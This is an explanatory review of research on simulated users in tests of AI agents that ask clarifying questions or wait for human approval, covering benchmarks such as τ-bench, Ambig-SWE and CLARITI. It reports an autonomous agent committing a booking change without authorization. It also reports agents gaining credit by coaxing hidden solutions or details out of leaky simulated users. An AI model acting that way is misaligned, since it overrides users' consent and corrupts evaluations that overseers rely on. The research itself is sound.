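# Simulated humans in tests of AI systems that need approval or ask for help

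## Why do studies of human-gated AI simulate the human?

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps by calling tools such as a web browser, a command line or a database. An autonomous system completes a task without involving anyone after the initial request. A human-gated system stops at certain points and cannot continue until a person answers a question, helps or gives permission. Engineers often call this "human in the loop".

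Stopping for a human takes time and attention, and may or may not improve the result. Researchers therefore test human-gated systems on hundreds of tasks, counting how many more succeed and how many bad actions are prevented. Many of these experiments replace the person with a second language model that plays the user, a program that answers questions using the correct answers, or a script that approves whatever the agent proposes. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes using a language model as the user as a dominant way to run interactive tests at scale. Dialogue-system researchers were already building statistical models of users in the 1990s, and later wrote rule-based ones by hand, according to *Goal Alignment in LLM-Based User Simulators for Conversational AI* (2025).

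### Four places for a person in one booking

A traveller might ask an agent to book a flight from New York to Seattle for Thursday. The request leaves out the cabin, budget and airport, so the agent may ask a clarifying question about a missing detail it needs. It may then write a plan and let the traveller edit it before any work starts, which researchers call co-planning. This can help even when the request is clear, since the traveller may know that the airline sells its cheapest seats only on its own site. Halfway through, the agent may get stuck, for example on a CAPTCHA (a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out), and need the traveller to take over the browser for a minute. Before it pays, it may have to wait at an approval gate, where the system holds a proposed action or plan until a person accepts or refuses it.

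Magentic-UI, an open-source research prototype from Microsoft, has all four. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic-UI*, give the example of an employee who wants a shuttle to work the next day. She corrects the booking link in the plan and clarifies the pick-up spot, interrupts the agent to choose a different seat, enters her payment details when the agent asks for them, and approves the booking. The system always asks for approval before uploading a file, never asks before scrolling a page, and uses another language model to judge whether to ask before clicking a button.

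Answering an agent's question is different from approving its action. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that take the initiative, makes this distinction formally. In its model, ordinary feedback of any kind updates the agent's belief about what the user wants. Permission is kept in a separate ledger that records which actions the user has authorized, for what purpose and until when. Only a verified act of consent, a change of scope or a revocation alters the ledger. So when the traveller replies "economy, please", the agent learns something about her preferences but gains no right to charge her card. For the same reason, a simulated user that answers questions convincingly may be a poor model of someone deciding whether to approve an action.

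Stops of this kind are common in working products, at least among those covered by surveys. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) surveyed 306 practitioners between July and October 2025, kept the 86 responses that described systems in production or pilot use, and separately interviewed 20 teams. Among the 60 deployed systems with data, 68% ran for ten steps or fewer before a human intervened, and 47% ran for fewer than five. The 68% covers human intervention in general, so it is not the share of systems with approval gates. Some of the interviewed teams give people a larger role. At one, an agent recommends fixes for faults in live software, and engineers carry them out. Pan and colleagues also report that 74% of deployed systems rely on people to check outputs, but that figure comes from 31 responses and concerns how teams evaluate their agents, which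 need not hold up any action. Respondents came largely through the researchers' own professional networks and events, and Pan and colleagues warn against reading the numbers as fixed estimates of prevalence.

### The same model with and without the person

To learn what the person contributes, researchers run the same base model (the underlying language model) on the same tasks with and without human gating, and compare the results. If the two versions used different models, researchers couldn't tell whether a gain came from the human or from the better model. They can usually remove the human by changing the system's configuration. For example, Mozannar and colleagues removed the user from Magentic-UI's team of agents, let plans go ahead without acceptance, and had the software approve every action automatically.

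In one airline task from *HAS-Bench* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a customer wants to move a booking to the cheapest economy flights on the following day. When the agent ran autonomously, it looked up the booking, asked nothing, kept the original business cabin and committed the change without authorization. When a user was available, the agent asked about the cabin, showed the user the candidate flights, requested permission to change the booking and made the change correctly. In another version, the user volunteered information and checked more of the details. That run also succeeded, but it took 50% more turns of conversation.

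Wu and colleagues tested five base models from 2024 and 2025 on all 397 of their tasks, which range from customer service to coding and bargaining. Averaged over models and domains, the human-gated version completed 8.4 percentage points more tasks than the autonomous one. On the 35 tasks built around an action that needs authorization, the share of runs without an unauthorized action rose by 26.9 points. The smallest model, Llama-3.1-8B, gained almost nothing, apparently because it could not use what the user told it. GPT-4.1 did worse on airline tasks, falling from 16.1% to 9.7%, but there were only 31 of these tasks, so the drop was from five successes to three.

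Throughout the main experiment, GPT-4.1 was instructed to play the user and had access to the user's private information. The 8.4-point gain therefore measures the benefit of access to GPT-4.1 in that role. Whether access to a person would provide the same benefit depends on how similar the two are.

### Why not use people?

The most obvious reason is that testing with real people would take too much of their time. The main comparison in HAS-Bench needs 1,985 human-gated runs (397 tasks for each of five models), even with a single attempt per task. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a participant would need 35 to 40 minutes for four conversations on τ-bench, a widely used set of customer-service tasks in retail and air travel. One of the paper's checks on simulated users took 1,380 conversations (115 retail tasks, four simulators and three repetitions).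 With real people, it would have taken 200 to 230 hours of participants' time. A developer who wanted to know whether a prompt change helped would have to repeat the test with new participants, because the previous ones would already know how the conversations go.

The agent's score also depends on which people take part. Seshadri and colleagues recruited people to talk to the same agent, which succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. That gap of 11 points is larger than the average gain that Wu and colleagues report from adding a user at all. A researcher who compares an autonomous system with a human-gated one tested on a few volunteers could easily mistake the effect of who volunteered for the effect of adding a human. Recruiting more participants would help, but they can be hard to find.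 Seshadri and colleagues aimed for about 40 people per group but recruited only 22 African American Vernacular English speakers aged 55 and over.

Simulated users avoid most of this trouble. Zhou and colleagues ran the τ-bench protocol with 451 real people on 165 tasks, and had 31 language models play the customer on the same tasks, in more than 5,000 conversations. They value simulators for "fast, repeatable experiments", even though they found simulated customers more cooperative than real ones. These experiments are not perfectly repeatable, because the same simulator gives somewhat different success rates from one run to the next, and a commercial model can be retired. Seshadri and colleagues considered using Claude 3.5 Sonnet to grade the difficulty of their tasks, but its developer had retired it.

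Developers also use simulated people to train conversational agents by reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries things out in conversation and receives a reward for what works. Real people are hardly an option for this because the agent needs a partner who will tolerate its trial and error.

### What kind of stand-in, and what job does it do?

A user simulator is a language model instructed or trained to play the user. In τ-bench, it receives a paragraph describing a customer's goal and constraints, such as a one-way ticket from New York to Seattle, then chats with the agent until the request is resolved or abandoned. An oracle always gives the correct answer or action when asked, for example by returning the stored answer "economy". A scripted approver applies a fixed rule to permission requests, and the simplest rule is to accept every one. Under that rule, the approval gate doesn't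 change what the agent does, so Mozannar and colleagues could use automatic approval to produce their autonomous version.

Interpreting these studies requires knowing what information the simulated user has, how often it is wrong and whether it is always available. Its information alone can change results considerably. Mozannar and colleagues gave Magentic-UI, running on GPT-4o, 162 questions from GAIA, a test of general assistants that requires browsing and file handling. The system answered 30.3% correctly on its own and 42.6% with a simulated user powered by a stronger model, o4-mini. It reached 51.9% with a simulated user that ran on the same GPT-4o but had a human-written solution plan for each question. Those plans often contain the answer, so the researchers tuned the simulated user's instructions to make it give hints without revealing the answer. It still revealed the answer in 6%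 of the tasks that the system answered itself. In another 18% of tasks, the system produced no final answer and the simulated user supplied one, so some of the gain came from the simulated user providing answers.

Mozannar and colleagues call these results a lower bound on the value of human feedback because real users can step in at any time with any input. That is a fair point about the freedom to interrupt. But few real users have a correct worked plan for each task they delegate, and fewer still reply the moment an agent gets stuck. The simulated user does both, so it is hard to say whether the results understate or overstate the value of real feedback.

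Error is easier to overlook because some stand-ins have an error rate fixed by design. An oracle is never wrong, while a script that accepts everything is wrong about every harmful request and right about every harmless one. The error rate of a user simulator isn't set in advance. The language model may misread its instructions or forget a constraint, and the experimenter finds out only by reading transcripts. Stand-ins that answer in seconds also leave out the delays that occur when a person is unavailable. A real traveller may be on a train when the agent reaches the payment page, and the fare may be gone by the time she looks.

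Simulated humans can also do two separate jobs, taking part in the task and rating the result. In τ-bench, a language model plays the customer, and a rule then checks whether the final state of the shop's or airline's database matches the expected one. Wu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as both the default user and the default judge, but in separate roles. *AgencyBench* (2026), a test of agents on long tasks, combines the jobs by giving the simulated user the scoring sheet. If the agent has met only six of ten criteria, the simulated user returns the four failed ones with reasons, and the agent tries again. To check this feedback, four experts wrote their own explanations of the unmet criteria in 50 runs, and four more scored the simulated user's feedback against them, giving an average of 4.69. This is decent evidence that the feedback is accurate, but not that real users behave this way, since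 people who hire an agent to build a website don't check it faultlessly against a list of ten criteria. The two jobs also need separate validation because Zhou and colleagues found that language models rate the experience of a conversation more generously than the people who had it.

### Measuring an approver's mistakes

For approvals, a single number for "how often it is wrong" will not do, because there are two ways to be wrong. The catch rate is the share of harmful or wrong requests that the approver refuses. The false-accept rate is the share of those same requests that the approver lets through, so it equals one minus the catch rate. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless requests that the approver refuses or flags. Take 100 requests, 5 of them harmful, and three approvers, with the middle one's figures invented for illustration:

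| Approver | Harmful requests refused (of 5) | Harmless requests refused (of 95) | Catch rate | False-accept rate | False-alarm rate | Correct decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Script that accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 95 |
| Fallible person | 3 | 19 | 60% | 40% | 20% | 79 |
| Oracle | 5 | 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100 |

The script makes 16 more correct decisions than the person, although it stops nothing. This happens when harmful requests are rare, which is why studies should report catch rate and false-alarm rate side by side. Of the person's 22 refusals, 19 block something harmless, and each of these false alarms leaves the agent to find another way or the user to sort it out.

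The catch rate is hard to measure because harmful requests are rare. If a test includes only 5, a single decision shifts the rate by 20 points. If 5% of requests are harmful, an approver would have to judge 2,000 to see 100 harmful ones, and somebody who has clicked through 1,900 harmless requests may no longer be reading carefully. Researchers call this decline in scrutiny approval fatigue. A script can judge 2,000 requests without tiring, so an experiment that relies on one cannot show how fatigue affects the catch rate unless somebody programs the decline into the script.

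## What does a simulated user know when it answers a clarifying question?

Clarifying questions are easier to test than approvals because a researcher can know the right answer in advance. The usual method starts from an existing benchmark in which every task has complete instructions and an automatic check on the result. The researcher removes some of the instructions, gives the agent the rest, and gives a simulated user the complete version. The agent can question the simulated user before doing the task, and the original check shows whether it succeeded. In the booking example, the complete task might be an economy ticket from New York to Seattle on Thursday for under $300, while the agent sees only "book me a flight to Seattle". If the agent asks about the budget, the simulated user tells it the $300 limit. Otherwise, it may buy a $500 ticket and fail.

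The researcher also runs the same agent with the complete instructions, and again with the shortened instructions and nobody to ask. The first run shows the most that asking questions could recover, and the second shows how well the agent does by guessing.

Removing text from a task doesn't always make a clarifying question necessary. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, therefore ran agents several times on each shortened task to see whether the missing text mattered. If every attempt fails, the detail was probably essential, and if every attempt succeeds, the agents could infer it. Sometimes every attempt gives the same result, which is wrong for the original task but right for the shortened one, because the deletion has created a different, clear task. For example, if a request to find all users aged 18 to 34 loses its age range, a sensible agent will find all users and see no need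 to ask. Of 233 shortened versions of 13 office tasks, 18 became new tasks of this kind. Agents always failed on 146, got varying results on 54 and reliably succeeded on 15. A benchmark that skipped this step would wrongly count the 18 as failures to ask.

### Shortened bug reports in Ambig-SWE

Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*, applied the method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug reports and feature requests ("issues") from 12 open-source Python projects. Each issue comes with tests that show whether an agent's change to the code works. GPT-4o rewrote every issue as a summary, with instructions to convey the general problem but leave out the details a coding agent would need to solve it. On average, the summaries kept 18% of the original words and 8.5% of the named entities. One summary reports that a method fails on byte input in Python 3 but doesn't name the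 method. When Claude Sonnet 4 asked which method it was, the simulated user answered Header.fromstring.

In the Full condition, the agent received the original issue and the developers' discussion of it. In the Hidden condition, it received only a summary and worked alone. In the Interaction condition, it received the summary and could question GPT-4o, which played the person who had reported the issue. GPT-4o was given the original issue, the developers' discussion and a list of the files to change. It had to answer only from this material, and otherwise say that it didn't have the information. The researchers told the agent that the user had useful hidden details, required it to ask for them, and allowed three rounds of questions. Qwen 3 Coder still tended to skip the questions, so the researchers had to add a step in which it could only ask.

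Each of the six models solved significantly more issues when it could ask questions than when it had only the summary, by up to 74% in relative terms. None did as well as it had with the full issue.

| Model | Issues solved when it could ask | As a share of its full-issue score | Questions per issue | Best accuracy at telling summaries from full issues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% or 62% | 89% | 4.0 | 89% |
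| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 39.6% | up to 80% | 3.8 | 84% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 26.8% | up to 80% | 3.5 | 63% |
| DeepSeek-v2 | about 7% | 59% | 4.6 | 69% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | about 5% | 54% | 2.6 | 52% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 46% or 55% | not reported | 6.0 | 50% |

Two rows have two success rates because the published numbers conflict. Vijayvargiya and colleagues give 41.8% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 46% for Qwen 3 Coder in their discussion of question quality. They also report success separately for issues where the agent did and did not ask which files to change, and combining those rates gives 62% and 55%. The figures for DeepSeek-v2 and Llama come from the same calculation, which matches the stated rate for Claude Sonnet 3.5. So the study doesn't show which of the two newest models made better use of the simulated user.

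The Hidden condition may also make some models look better than they are. Qwen 3 Coder sometimes solved a summarized issue by confidently assuming the missing details, and Vijayvargiya and colleagues suspect that some models had seen the solutions in training. A model that remembers the fix needs the user less, which makes questions look less valuable.

All of these success rates come from agents that were required to ask questions. To test whether agents would notice missing information on their own, the researchers randomly gave them either a full issue or a summary and made questions optional. A model that ignored the difference would score 50%. With a neutral instruction to ask if anything was unclear, Claude Sonnet 4 asked nothing on 44% of the summaries, Sonnet 3.5 on 81% and Haiku 3.5 on 97%. With stronger encouragement, Sonnet 4 asked nothing on only 18% of the summaries and asked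 needlessly on 3% of the full issues. Llama, when encouraged, asked about nearly everything, including 93% of the full issues. Qwen 3 Coder never asked under any instruction.

Forcing a model to ask questions therefore raises the measured benefit of having a user available. Qwen 3 Coder improved significantly when the researchers forced it to ask, but without that requirement it would have gained nothing, however much the user knew.

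### Deliberate and natural vagueness

Vijayvargiya and colleagues used GPT-4o to summarize issues with the important details removed, then compared the summaries with issues that human annotators had marked as underspecified in the larger SWE-bench collection. The real issues contained more code snippets, error messages, file references, steps to reproduce the problem, links and half-finished sentences. No feature was more common in the summaries. Some real issues are just as bare, such as a request for little more than ASCII printing of singularity functions in a mathematics library. But GPT-4o generally removed more than real reporters leave out.

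Asking a simulated user helps more when the designer has removed more information from the task. Pu and colleagues tested this on MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tasks that require many different tools, counting a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeded. Access to a simulated user raised the success rates of five models by an average of 20 percentage points when one piece of information was deleted, and by 34 points when two were. Ambig-SWE therefore probably overstates how much a round of questions would help with an ordinary vague report, which often still includes the error message. Removing more information should also make the gap easier to notice, so models that missed it in Ambig-SWE's summaries would probably do no better with natural reports.

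Vijayvargiya and colleagues did not run their agents on the natural issues because no complete version exists to compare with. Anyone who uses this method has the same problem, since a simulated user can only withhold details that somebody once wrote down. Real reporters often leave out a detail because they don't know it, and then asking them doesn't help. A benchmark made by deleting details doesn't include this case, because somebody always knew the missing detail.

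### Which questions are worth asking: CLARITI

Two of the same researchers later studied what a bug reporter could be expected to answer. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) read annotators' comments on 112 seriously underspecified issues and sorted the missing information into six categories: error information, expected behaviour, implementation details, steps to reproduce the problem, software versions and external references. GPT-5 then rewrote each of the 500 SWE-bench Verified issues three times, each time leaving out a random selection of these categories. An agent running on Seed OSS 36B, an open-weight model, attempted 700 of the rewritten issues without asking questions. It solved 23.7%, compared with 43.8% of the complete issues.

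To see which omissions mattered most, the researchers trained statistical models to predict success from the categories of information present in each issue. They then calculated Shapley values, which estimate each category's contribution to a prediction, averaged over the possible combinations of the others. Error information had the highest value (0.183), followed by implementation details (0.098), expected behaviour (0.057) and external references (0.036). An error message often includes a file name or a failure point, which may save the agent a long search.

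This ranking is tentative, since the uncertainty ranges overlap and the researchers call it an indicative trend. They report that their statistical models predicted success with over 80% accuracy, against 52% for always guessing the more common outcome. But if only 23.7% of attempts succeeded, always guessing failure would be right about 76% of the time, unless the researchers balanced the data first. They also conclude that the information people omit most often isn't the information that matters most, citing expected behaviour as missing from 65% of vague issues and error information from 33%. Their table reverses these percentages. If the table is right, the most commonly missing category is also the most useful one to ask about.

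A question about something important is useless if the user can't answer it. The researchers counted a question as answerable if the full issue contained the answer and the rewritten one did not. GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 nano wrote questions for all 500 issues, and GPT-5 judged whether they were answerable. The answerable questions tended to be about something small and specific that the user could see or do. A request for the stack trace is answerable, but a question about the order in which internal components run usually isn't. Asking for a ten-line script that shows the problem works better than asking for a description of the whole architecture.

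As the number of questions per issue rose, success levelled off and the share of answerable questions fell. The researchers attribute this to models running out of good questions and filling the agent's working context with irrelevant material from the extra ones. This is plausible, but issues that prompt many questions may also be harder to solve, which would produce part of the pattern.

The researchers used these findings to train CLARITI, a model with 8 billion parameters that does nothing but write clarifying questions. It learned first from 3,000 examples of vague issues paired with suitable questions, then by reinforcement learning on 1,000 more issues. Rewarding it only when a coding agent went on to fix the bug would have been too expensive, because each set of questions would require an agent run of up to 30 steps. Instead, a second language model scored each set of questions on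 four measures:

1. Non-redundancy: the share of questions that the vague issue doesn't already answer.
2. Diversity: the share that aren't generic or close copies of other questions.
3. Answerability: the share that the full issue answers.
4. Relevance: the average weight of the categories the questions address, with weights taken from the Shapley values.

The reward was the average of the four scores, and a set of questions that failed at one stage received no credit for the later ones. The order matters because a question already answered in the vague issue is easy to answer from the full issue, and would otherwise earn credit for answerability.

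On 250 vague issues, the same coding agent worked with questions from different sources. GPT-5 supplied the answers from the full text.

| Source of the questions | Issues solved | Questions per issue | Share answerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 22.4% | 0 | n/a |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 | 33.9% |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 | 36.9% |
| CLARITI | 36.80% | 3.0 | 37.3% |
| Full issue, no questions needed | 41.6% | n/a | n/a |

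CLARITI led GPT-5 by three issues out of 250, so the two performed about equally well, but CLARITI needed 41% fewer questions. Of its questions, 26.4% were about error information, compared with 10.2% of GPT-5's. For a bug that put stray spaces into PDF documents, CLARITI began by asking for screenshots of the correct and incorrect output. Sometimes it asked nothing, as with one issue where all of GPT-5's questions were unanswerable.

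The rewards for relevance and answerability both seem to matter. Success fell to 32.0% without the relevance reward. Without the answerability reward, it fell to 24.4%, barely above the result with no questions. The researchers take the larger fall as confirmation that unanswerable questions do harm. However, the version trained without the answerability reward still asked answerable questions 34.1% of the time, slightly more often than GPT-5 nano, whose questions led to 29.6% success. So something besides answerability must also have changed.

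A question counts as answerable here if the answer is already in the issue text. GPT-5 nano asked whether the stray spaces also appeared in the HTML version of the document, and the judge marked the question unanswerable because the original report didn't mention it. A real reporter could build the HTML version and look. The simulated user can't investigate, which lowers the measured value of such questions. The same restriction shaped CLARITI's training. The researchers accept that real users may be able to answer more or less than the issue text suggests.

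### Knowing too much, and never getting it wrong

In Ambig-SWE, the simulated reporter has the opposite problem, because it knows which files the fix should change. Someone who has just run into a bug often doesn't. Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 59.5% of issues when it asked for the file locations and 37.9% when it did not. The model chose when to ask, so differences between the issues may explain part of the gap. Even if the file list explained all of it, the list would have added only about two percentage points to Sonnet 3.5's overall score, because the model asked for the files in just 9% of issues. The same calculation for DeepSeek-v2, which asked in 31% of issues, gives 2.6 points, over a third of everything it solved. This unrealistic knowledge can make weak agents look considerably more capable than they are.

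Vijayvargiya and colleagues said in *Ambig-SWE* that they wanted a controlled way to supply information, not an imitation of real users. That is reasonable for testing whether an agent can use an answer, but it makes the result a poor estimate of what a real person reporting an issue would contribute.

The simulated users in Ambig-SWE and CLARITI are also meant to give either the correct answer or none, but people forget things, misread questions and guess. In an experiment in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026), participants answered an assistant's questions about a photograph on the screen in front of them, and one still replied "I think maybe gothic revival". A confident wrong answer can be worse than no answer, because the agent will build on it. Leaving out such answers raises the measured benefit of asking.

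Simulated users can also have unlimited patience. Designers usually deal with this by limiting the number of questions, as in Ambig-SWE, or by making the simulated user give up. M R and colleagues tested their assistants with both patient simulated users and impatient ones, who stopped answering at a point the assistant couldn't predict. On average, the assistants recovered about 5 percentage points less of the hidden detail from the impatient users. This test covers users who stop answering, but not users whose answers become shorter and more careless.

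### Users who volunteer the answer

Some simulated users supply all the missing information in response to any question. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) removed details such as colour and material from half of a set of shopping requests. An agent that asked for clarification on one of these received the complete original request, however poor its question. This tests whether an agent recognizes that something is missing, but not whether it asks a good question. *AM-Bench* (2026) has no simulated user. It uses the agent's result with complete instructions as its estimate of what clarification could achieve, on the stated assumption that asking would restore everything. Like the shopping test, this gives a best-case result.

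A simulated user that talks freely can have the same effect less obviously. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) describes an agent trained with a simulated user that was told to reveal its information gradually. Whenever the agent asked whether there was anything else it should know, the simulated user revealed the next hidden detail, so the agent soon learned to ask little else. The researchers switched to a stricter simulated user for training but kept the cooperative one for testing, so vague questions could still get more credit in testing than they deserved.

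The usual remedy is to make the simulated user answer only what the agent asks. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026), a benchmark of vague everyday requests, the simulated user releases a detail only if the question closely matches it, and releases each detail once. For example, if the agent asks whether there are any requirements for a meal and the question matches only the occasion, the agent learns only the occasion. *iPrefBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate phones, has a similar rule. In one task, a user wants to repay a friend who bought concert tickets for both of them. When the agent asks which friend, the simulated user gives the name, but it gives the amount, $85, only in a separate reply.

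Most people would probably just say "Theo, I owe him $85." Strict rules like these stop an agent from getting credit for lazy questions, but they also make it ask more questions than a real conversation would need. When the number of questions is limited, they lower the measured benefit.

### Refusals and leaks

A simulated user that has the solution must also be able to refuse to reveal it. In *BIRD-INTERACT* (Huo, Xu and colleagues, 2025), an agent turns a vague request into a database query, and the simulated user has access to the correct query. The researchers collected 2,100 questions that an agent might ask, and human experts labelled how the simulated user should respond to each. Ordinary simulated users, given only instructions about their role, mishandled up to 67.4% of the questions they should have refused. An agent could therefore raise its score just by asking for part of the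 solution.

Huo and colleagues reduced the failure rate to as little as 2.7% by splitting the reply into two steps. First, a language model only classifies the question as being about an ambiguity that the designers planted, about some other reasonable detail of the query, or something the user shouldn't answer. Then the simulated user writes a reply that fits the classification, using the relevant fragment of the correct query if there is one. Human experts also played the user on 100 of the tasks, and the success rates of seven systems with these experts correlated more strongly with their success rates under the two-step version (0.84) than under the ordinary version with the same model (0.61).

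Even when a simulated user declines to answer, its reply may help the agent work out what important information is missing. In LHAW, the simulated user answers questions about the deleted text and tells the agent to use its best judgement on everything else. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), the simulated user replies "That is irrelevant" if its background material contains no answer. A real user may say "no idea" to the one question that matters, so an agent that has learned to treat a refusal as a sign of irrelevance would do worse with people than in the test.

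Some designers avoid the problem by giving the simulated user less to reveal. In *VitaBench 2.0* (2026), where agents have to work out a person's preferences over a long series of interactions, the simulated user doesn't have access to those preferences. It can't leak them, but it also can't answer sensible questions about them unless the designers have prepared a reply. Researchers may also vary the rules by task. In *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026), the simulated user for mathematics problems has the correct answer and says whether the agent is right, but may not give hints. An agent can still keep proposing answers until the user accepts one. For programming tasks, the simulated user has a full description of what the software should do and can answer questions about it, but may not paste it in or write code.

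The request itself, like the simulated user, may leak information that the designers meant to hide. *MemAudit* (2026), a test of what agents remember about their users, gave each request to a separate language model with no other information. If that model could recover the hidden answer from the wording, it rejected or rewrote the task. Without this check, an agent could score well while learning nothing from the user.

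Other researchers check the conversations afterwards. M R and colleagues had a language model examine 667 answers for each of two trained assistants, to identify the hidden details in each answer and whether the assistant had asked for them. The simulated user rarely volunteered anything. But the check also counted a detail as requested if the assistant had asked only about its general topic, and training had taught the assistant to ask broader questions, such as what should be included in the background. Such questions can legitimately bring out a lot of information, from people as well as from simulated users, but they make it harder to tell a fair answer from a leak. *ReqElicitGym* (2026), in which an agent interviews someone about the software they want, instead compares the simulated user's disclosures with those of real users over 555 turns of conversation. Agreement was 0.73 on Cohen's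 kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the simulated user rarely revealed something that a real one would have withheld.

An agent can also score well by asking about every missing detail, whether or not it matters, if the score counts recovered details, as it does in the image experiments by M R and colleagues. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) includes control items to catch this. These are hidden facts about the situation that make no difference to the agent's decision. The benchmark values an answer by how much it improves the decision, so learning one of these facts adds nothing to the agent's score.

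## How closely do simulated users resemble real ones?

Clarification benchmarks control what a simulated user knows and when it can reveal it. Real people may also answer in two words, misread a question or lose patience. To see how much this matters, researchers can run the same test with a language model as the user and again with people. Any difference between the results is called the sim-to-real gap, a term borrowed from robotics. Two research groups measured it in 2026, both using τ-bench.

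### How τ-bench works

Each τ-bench task combines a customer's instructions, the database of a shop or airline, and policies the agent must follow. In one retail task, the customer wants to swap the desk lamp in an order for the cheapest one available, have any difference put on a gift card, and know the total refund. Only the customer sees these instructions. The agent has tools for looking up and changing records, and the two exchange messages until the customer ends the conversation.

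A program then scores the conversation as 1 or 0. It compares the final database with the single correct final state, so an agent that picks the second-cheapest lamp fails. It also searches the agent's messages for any information the customer had to receive, such as the refund total. The benchmark has 115 retail and 50 airline tasks.

Because the customer communicates only through text, researchers can put a person in that role without changing the agent, the database or the scoring.

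### 451 people in the customer's role

Zhou and colleagues used GPT-5.2 as the agent in every conversation. For each of the 165 tasks, they collected three conversations with US residents hired through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. The participants read the customer's instructions, played the customer and filled in a survey. In other conversations, 31 language models played the customer: 18 proprietary models, nine open ones, and four that other researchers had trained to imitate users or human conversation.

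GPT-5 screened the human conversations and dropped those where the participant seemed to have ignored the instructions or rushed the survey. One of the researchers checked 51 conversations, agreeing with 34 of GPT-5's 36 acceptances but saying they would have kept 6 of the 15 it rejected. The screening removes spam, but it probably also removes some of the inattentive customers a real service has to serve.

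The researchers summarized their measurements in the User-Sim Index, which runs from 0 to 100 and is the average of six scores:

1. Communication style: how long, polite, varied and repetitive the customer's messages are.
2. Information pattern: how much the customer reveals in each message, and how early.
3. Clarification: how often the customer sounds unsure or certain, asks questions or pushes back.
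4. Error reaction: how often the customer shows emotion, accuses the agent or tries another approach.
5. Outcome: how closely the agent's success rate with the simulator matches its rate with people on tasks of similar difficulty.
6. Evaluation: how closely the simulator's survey answers match people's.

The first four scores use the Sørensen–Dice coefficient. If M is the simulator's average on some measure and H is the human average, the score is 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H). For example, 29.0% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's. The score is 100 × 2 × 1.0 / (1.0 + 29.0), or about 6.7. The same formula gives these scores for some of GPT-4o's other habits:

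| Share of the customer's messages that... | People | GPT-4o | Dice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| have three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% | 6.7 |
| contain a polite expression | 15.3% | 49.0% | 47.6 |
| express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% | 66.7 |
| change approach | 8.4% | 19.1% | 61.1 |

The formula compares averages, so a simulator can score well even if its users vary less than real ones. If half of all customers were always polite and the other half never were, a simulator that was polite in half of its messages in every conversation would score 100 on politeness.

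DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index, 76.0. Comparing the groups of human participants with one another gave 92.7, a more reasonable ceiling than 100. The best simulators came within about 5 points of the scores between human groups on clarification (83.1 against 88.0) and error reaction (88.1 against 93.5), but did much worse on communication style (60.8 against 87.4). More capable models weren't reliably more realistic. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, and the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7.

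The transcripts of one task illustrate these numbers. A customer returns an air purifier, and the agent asks for a name, a postcode and, if possible, an order number. The human participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273", failed the identity check, tried again with a username, and later wasn't sure which order it was. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, gave the details in full sentences and said it didn't remember the order number. It finished in three messages, compared with the person's eight.

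In an airline task, the agent had trouble finding a customer's trip from New York to Chicago. The human playing the customer repeatedly replied "Wrong reservation". When GPT-4o played the customer and the agent had the same trouble, GPT-4o apologized, asked for help and then told the agent to add three bags to a reservation the agent had just said was for a different trip. A person might do that too, but a simulated customer that agrees so readily would be a poor test of approval gates.

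The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with human customers and did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching up to 77.8%. Zhou and colleagues call simulators an "easy mode" because they volunteer information, go along with the agent's mistakes and rarely show annoyance. The explanation is plausible, but the study doesn't test which of these behaviors raises the success rate.

A simulator with a high overall index can still produce an unrealistic success rate. The outcome score groups tasks by difficulty and averages the gap between the agent's success rate with the simulator and its success rate with people. The gap between groups of people was 8.1 percentage points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the same gap as a simulator, although its overall index was only 60.3. GPT-5.1 had an index of 73.5 but a gap of 17.2 points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet would be the better simulator for a researcher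 who only wants to estimate how often an agent will succeed with real customers, even though it sounds less like one.

### The customer's view of success

Participants often disagreed with τ-bench's automatic score. They reported success in 70.6% of the conversations that scored 0, and they judged 33% of those that scored 1 unsuccessful or only partly successful. Cramér's V, which measures association on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.168 between the two verdicts.

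Some of this disagreement is expected. If the shop's policy forbids an exchange, an agent can score 1 for refusing it, even though the customer doesn't get what they asked for. Of the conversations that participants described as blocked by policy, 81% scored 1. A customer may also leave satisfied without noticing that the agent has ordered the wrong lamp. Later audits of τ-bench also found faults in its tasks and scoring, so the program isn't always right either. Because the two verdicts measure different things, a study of whether human involvement helps should state which one it uses.

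Having a language model fill in the survey doesn't solve the problem. When GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations, it scored the agent's human-likeness 1.11 points higher than people did, on a question with only three possible answers. It was also slightly less likely than people to rate the task as complete.

### Whose behaviour should a simulator match?

Seshadri and colleagues used fewer tasks than Zhou and colleagues but a wider range of people. They recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play the customer in 18 retail tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent. The Americans were White speakers of Standard American English or Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, in three age groups. Participants in the other countries were 18 to 34. Each person did four of the tasks. The researchers removed names and personality cues from the instructions so that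 participants would behave naturally.

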